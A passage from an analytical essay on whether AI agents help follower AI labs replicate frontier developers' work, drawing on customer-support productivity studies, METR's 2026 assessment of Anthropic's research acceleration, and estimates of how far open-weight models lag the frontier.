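The agents made less use of the archive than one might expect, and their chains of citations were no longer than random citation would produce. In separate trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of trying other approaches. Agents apparently don't build on a shared record, at least unless someone decides which earlier results deserve attention.

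The quality of the studies is also uneven. In a blind comparison of 202 of them with similar papers by people, two Gemini models rated the agents' papers about two points higher out of ten for rigour and 0.39 lower for novelty. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) puts the novelty finding more strongly, reporting that the agents introduced far fewer new concepts. The agents' whole advantage in the ratings came from the first laboratory, which used a structured replication procedure. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

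The procedure probably mattered, but the first laboratory differed from the others in more than its procedure, and the ratings are not very reliable. The same experiment tested 21 set-ups in which a model judged papers from the text alone, and all 21 failed a simple check against scrambled text.

A follower training on this archive would also have to filter out the bad research practices it contains. Of 552 summaries that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement. *ML-AutoResearch* could discard poor attempts automatically because each task had a score, but there is no such score for interpretations, and agents are better at checking numbers than at noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow. Most of the experiments used models of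 at most 14 billion parameters, so the archive probably teaches little about training at scale.

### A case from customer support

The best evidence that a model can pass on the habits of skilled workers comes from customer support, not AI research. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company. The company gave them an assistant, built on a version of OpenAI's GPT, that followed each chat and suggested replies, which workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet.

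Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled and least experienced gained about 30%, while the best and most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. With the assistant, workers with two months in the job did as well as those with more than six months and no assistant.

The economists think the model had picked up what good workers do differently, which nobody had needed to write down. Several findings fit this. Less skilled workers began to write more like skilled ones after the assistant arrived. When the software failed for a time, workers who had used it still did better than before they had it, so they had learned something and were not just copying out replies. Those who had followed its suggestions most closely kept the most improvement.

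A later experiment supports this pattern only in part. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave randomly chosen support workers at Alibaba an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker workers again gained most, and chats became faster and earned better ratings. But customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often. The top fifth of workers got worse on both ratings and repeat contacts, apparently because the tool disrupted how they handled several chats at once. The tool seems to have passed on the manner of a good worker more than the ability to fix the problem.

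In AI research, a follower's engineers resemble the new employees, and an assistant trained on experts' work could quickly bring them up to a decent standard. But call centres are unusually good places to learn from because they produce an enormous number of chats, each recorded in full, with a result known within days. A leading laboratory may do only a few very large training runs a year, and its experts do some of their reasoning in conversation or alone.

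Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the best workers increasingly followed the assistant's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. They warn that if these workers contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the model will have less to learn from. The same could happen to a firm whose engineers let agents do all the debugging.

### How codification changes what a leader has to protect

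When a leading firm writes down what its engineers know, or trains it into a model, that tacit know-how becomes more like a secret fact. The firm can use it much more easily, since a new employee can start from the written instructions and a thousand agents can follow them on the same afternoon. But the firm now has to guard it, because written instructions can be copied in seconds. Tacit know-how needed no guarding because an outsider could not simply take it. The British laboratories that wanted a TEA laser, for example, had to learn from people who had built one.

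A file of written procedures can leave a firm in more ways than a person's experience can. Employees who change jobs take only their own experience, some of which fades, but with a folder of these files they could take a whole team's. A contractor or an intruder could take the files without understanding the work. Researchers may also publish procedures deliberately, as Hans and Bilionis did. Firms could respond by limiting who can open the files, but the files are useful partly because every engineer and agent can read them.

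A leader can also give away its craft by selling a model trained on its best researchers' sessions. Some of those researchers' habits would reach every subscriber, including engineers at rival firms, much as the support assistant spread good workers' habits to beginners. Results from the student models trained on GPT-5's logs suggest that a follower could then pass some of these habits on to a model of its own. The leader can prevent this by keeping the specially trained version for internal use, but it would give up the income from selling it.

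There seems to be no public count of how much of the leading firms' craft is now in such files, or how often they leak, so the size of the risk can only be guessed. The public material comes mostly from universities, small companies and followers, and it concerns small experiments. The most valuable records would be logs of large runs that went wrong, which few organisations have. The leading firms' agents add to these private records every day. Codification therefore helps the most experienced organisations most, at least at first.

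Stolen or leaked instructions would also lose some of their value in another firm. An instruction to submit a job through a certain tool, or to distrust a certain group of servers, is useless to anyone without that tool or those servers. Even a change of harness can greatly reduce an agent's ability, as GPT-5.4's results on CORE-Bench showed. Rules that sound general may also apply only where they were learned. Another team could quickly copy the K2-Horizon program that restarts training after a loss spike, but knowledge of when to expect spikes is harder to transfer. What the K2-Horizon team had learned from its previous model did not hold even for its own next one.

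## What cheaper replication does to the leaders' lead

Even if agents help a follower match each of a leader's models sooner, the leader's lead may grow, because the leader can use agents too. Two small calculations show how these effects combine.

### How much time agents can save

Suppose a follower takes six months to match a leader's new model. Its engineers spend 60% of that time writing code, running small experiments and debugging, and agents make this work three times faster. The other 40% goes to the full training run, guessing what the leader has kept secret and deciding which results to trust, none of which agents speed up. By Amdahl's law, the job then takes 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6 of the original time, or 3.6 months.

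Making agents faster brings diminishing gains. If agents did their share ten times faster, the job would take about 2.8 months, and even with infinitely fast agents it would take 2.4. Agents that worked at the original threefold speed but did 80% of the job would also bring it down to 2.8 months. A follower in this position should therefore care as much about which new parts of the job agents can take over as about how quickly they do the parts they already handle. Money can shorten some of the remaining time, since more processors finish a training run sooner, but agents do little to reduce the cost of each full-size trial.

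The follower also can't start copying a model until it knows the model exists. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind the major AI products spend months in internal use before release. If the leader keeps a model to itself for two months, the follower's lag is eight months instead of six. The agents in this example cut the copying work by 40%, but they cut the total lag by only 30%, to 5.6 months.

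### When a shorter lag leaves a wider gap

The capability gap is roughly the leader's pace of progress multiplied by the lag. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a six-month lag means a gap of 7 points. If agents cut the lag to four months while the leader's pace doubles to 28 points a year, the gap grows to 28 × 4/12, or about 9.3 points, even though the follower copies faster than before.

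The gap stays the same if the pace rises and the lag falls by the same factor. If the pace doubles, the lag has to halve, to three months. The last column below combines the two calculations, assuming that the whole six-month lag is replication work.

| Leader's pace compared with before | Gap if the lag is four months | Lag that keeps the gap at 7 points | Share of the work agents must make three times faster |
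|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 6.1 points | 4.6 months | 35% |
| 1.4 times | 6.5 points | 4.3 months | 43% |
| 2 times | 9.3 points | 3.0 months | 75% |
| 3 times | 14.0 points | 2.0 months | 100% |

The follower in the first example, whose agents speed up 60% of the work, does not fall further behind as long as the leader's pace increases by a factor of less than about 1.67.

Multiplying the lag by the pace gives the exact gap only when the pace has been steady for the length of the lag. Suppose the lag has already fallen to four months on the day the leader's pace doubles. The gap is 4.7 points that day, back to 7 two months later, and 9.3 after four months. Anyone who measured the gap early would conclude that the follower was catching up.

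A follower can stay the same number of months behind only by moving as fast as the leader. If a follower that is 7 points and six months behind keeps improving at 14 points a year while the leader speeds up to 28, the gap grows to 21 points and nine months after a year. When leaders accelerate, followers may need a great deal of help from agents just to keep the lag from growing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

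The best public evidence on a leader's pace comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

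This is measured with Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method familiar from school exams, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, so a model can get a score without taking every benchmark. Anthropic's version covers some 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR put this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

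METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. With the round numbers above, that would be about 11 of the extra 14 points a year. But METR also reports that AI can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The gain seems to come from people working faster with agents. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

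Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

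The redactions are weak evidence about what protects a leader. If Anthropic's reason is sincere, it believes a rival could gain from a few pages of numbers. That is plausible, because a firm that knew which kind of research was producing results, or where a leader had got stuck, could choose its own experiments better. Such numbers are secret facts rather than tacit know-how, and if they leaked, agents would not need to infer them from a paper. But firms have many reasons to keep such figures private, and the danger of helping competitors is a convenient one to give.

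### Doubts about the doubling

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would hide part of it. If a follower shortens its lag from six months to four, the gap shrinks slightly, from 7 points to 6.5, at 1.4 times the old pace, but grows to 8.9 at 1.9 times. Other choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

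Publicly available models showed little sign of a doubling in the first months. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, a rate of about 14 points a year. This comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only two models over five months and each score is uncertain by several points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

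If the leaders make a one-time jump, the gap widens until followers reproduce whatever caused the jump, then returns to its old size. If the leaders' pace itself has risen, the gap stays wide until the lag shortens.

According to Epoch AI, AI progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, when AI was not doing much of the research. At roughly that time, developers turned to reasoning models, which they train to work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the recent speed-up could likewise come from a new training method.

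Anthropic's own estimates do little to settle the matter. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. An earlier Anthropic report relied on a staff survey that METR (2026) considered weak evidence, because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly. Anthropic also says that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain.

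METR has reason to be careful with Anthropic because it could lose future access if it criticises the redactions. One member of its team had also declined a job offer from the company, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain the result. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A pace of 1.4 to 2 times the old one seems the most reasonable estimate, and it applies to only one company.

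### How far followers trail

Most estimates of the lag concern open-weight models, since anyone can test them and their developers are mostly followers. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro from November. Kimi was therefore between five and eight months behind at release. GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, scored about 8 points higher.

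Because these scores are so uncertain, it is hard to tell when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. It repeats the comparison for every day in the period and averages the results. From January to May 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months, or six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

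At 14 points a year, a four-month lag equals only 4.7 points, while a six-month lag equals 7, much closer to the gap Epoch AI measured. The stricter six-month lag is therefore the better one to multiply by the pace. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points has the same mismatch between lag and gap.

*How far behind are open models?*, by the people who run the coding test WeirdML, uses a different method. It compares the dates when closed and open models first passed a given score on each of 17 benchmarks. Open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are not publicly available. Open-weight developers probably train towards the public tests more than the leaders do. However, some of the lag on private benchmarks may come from third-party hosts running open models badly, and from closed developers having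 access to supposedly private questions. OpenAI, for example, has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

In August, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier and thought the gap in cyber capabilities was closing, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the two latest figures.

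| When | What the comparison covers | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's index | 3 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch's index | 4 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch's index, counting only a higher score | 6 months |
| 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| August 2026 | British estimate, with a focus on cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
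| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch's index of cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

Nothing here suggests that the lag has shrunk since agents became useful. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. The WeirdML team found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when agents could seldom finish a task that took a person an hour, and has grown since. The rise on Epoch's index is small, and it comes from comparing an average over almost three years with one over five months. The later rows use other tests, so they can't extend the trend. No one knows how long the lag would now be if followers had no agents.

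A follower only a few months behind can still be far less capable than the leader. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older, on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. By then Claude Fable 5 scored nine points above both. The next month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. On 35 benchmarks that the company published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

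Firms that don't release their weights may follow the leaders more closely than open-weight developers do. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index in April 2026, between a December model from OpenAI and a February model from Anthropic, so it was two to four months behind. Meta can spend far more on computing than the open-weight developer Moonshot can. This is only one model, but it suggests that open-weight models lag partly because their developers have less money and fewer processors.

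### The case that agents erode the lead

Followers don't have to build the agents that help them. Kinniment and colleagues measured their longest time horizons on public models, so a follower can rent the same ability, and open-weight agents are becoming capable as well. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The agent had to work out each flaw from its fix, which is a little like working out a method's code from its description in a paper.

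Delaney and Acharya, who expect the leaders to pull away, ask, "Why release an automated AI research system that could help competitors catch up?" They assume that a rival with the same agent would gain on the company that sold it. Denain and Wu's argument about spending supports this assumption, because a firm that learns second-hand what works can skip many of the failed experiments that the leader paid for.

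Leaders may also run short of improvements to find. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* starts from Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's figure that human researchers make training about four times as efficient each year. According to the essay, automated research might raise that to eightfold, or to only 4.8-fold if people were already finding most of the practical gains. The essay describes a fortyfold gain as possible but unlikely.

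If the index rises by a fixed amount for each doubling of efficiency, we can put these figures into the model of the gap. Progress from efficiency would run at 2.7, 1.5 or 1.1 times its old speed (the ratios of log 40, log 8 and log 4.8 to log 4). The follower in the first example keeps up as long as the leader's pace stays below 1.67 times its old level, so it would lose ground only in the 2.7 case. Extra hardware also drives progress, and agents don't speed that up directly, so the ratios for overall progress would be nearer to one.

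A lead can also become less valuable without shrinking. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* commented that some customers need only a certain level of ability, and an experienced programmer may be content with an open model that reaches it. That reduces the leader's sales more than its technical lead, though those sales pay for the leader's next model.

Agents have been on sale throughout the period in which the measured lag has not shrunk, which weakens the case that they reduce the leaders' lead. Defenders of that case can reply that the most capable agents are only months old, and that the share of the job agents don't yet speed up will presumably fall.

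### The case that the lead compounds

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they sell and run them with something like 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users have. That figure is loose, and it compares AI companies with the public, when the relevant comparison is with other AI companies. But whatever the number, a leader's researchers can use each new model before any rival can rent it, so they have already used it to work on its successor by the time followers get it.

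Delaney and Acharya argue that this advantage should grow, because a firm gains more from keeping its models to itself as they get better at research. They cite a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offers only to its engineers. They add that a thief who wanted to take the lead rather than follow closely would have to steal internal models, because released ones are already months old.

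Revenue and records also help the leaders stay ahead. As Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, more revenue buys more compute, which makes for better models to sell. Leaders also accumulate logs of large training runs that nobody else has, although written procedures can leak more easily than experience. Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027.

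A leader that keeps an agent secret, however, gives up the income from selling it. Releasing the agent after a short delay may be the best compromise, but then the advantage lasts only as long as the delay. A shortage of compute could also limit how much leaders gain from agents. If their researchers already have more ideas than they have the processors to test, extra agents will mostly add to the backlog.

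So far the evidence slightly supports compounding. The leaders' pace has probably risen and the lag has not fallen, which should widen the gap. Epoch's measured gap grew from about 7 points to 8, but that change is well within the measurement's uncertainty and much smaller than a doubled pace would produce at a constant lag. Either the doubling had not reached public models by May, or Anthropic's pace is not typical of the leaders.

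### Other ways to catch up

If next year's estimates showed the lag falling to three months, that would not show that agents had supplied the leaders' know-how, because followers have been closing gaps for years by other means. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o's release. DeepSeek R1 then matched several of the scores of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 4.3 months after its release. Both happened before agents could do much research.

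In distillation, a firm sends a leader's stronger model a large number of questions, which agents can help prepare, and trains its own model on the answers. Its model acquires some of the leader's skills, but the firm doesn't learn how the leader produced them.

Staff who change jobs take with them their judgement and some idea of which approaches failed, and a dozen of them may be more useful than any number of agents reading papers. Anson Ho of Epoch AI raised both distillation and talent in an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese and open-model companies could compete with the frontier. Open publication also closes gaps, since followers can adopt published methods and open-weight developers learn from one another's releases. Know-how can also be stolen. Delaney and Acharya mention a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers design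 models.

Followers also benefit from coming later. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 estimate speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Distillation, published methods, better hardware and agents could each explain part of the reduction in training compute.

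A growing lag calls for the same caution, because a leader could lengthen it by blocking distillation or buying more processors even if agents were helping followers a great deal.

### What data would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence on whether agents speed up replication would be the time between a method's publication and its first appearance in a follower's model. If they do, that interval should have shortened since 2025, most of all for methods published without code, which leave an agent the most work to do. Distillation would not shorten it, since copying a model's answers does not reveal how to build a particular optimiser or data pipeline.

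Training costs offer another test. Distillation can't pass on methods that barely show in a model's answers, so a follower whose costs fell as quickly as the leader's would have to be getting its methods some other way. Hiring records could show whether the improvement followed the arrival of people from the leading firm. Leaders could also check their request logs for the bulk questioning that distillation requires, and see whether a follower slowed down after losing access.

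The most direct evidence would come from followers' records of the engineers' hours, GPU-hours and failed attempts behind each result they replicated. If a firm gave agents to some teams before others, researchers could compare those teams as Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared support workers. An outside group could also have teams replicate the same recipe each year, with and without agents, at a scale small enough to repeat.

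Measuring the gap between leaders and followers properly would require private benchmarks and the dates when leaders finished their models, as well as their release dates. Such records exist, since METR saw scores for Anthropic's internal models. Matching figures from followers are scarcer. For example, MiniMax has published the share of its reinforcement learning team's work that its model does, but not the hours behind that figure.
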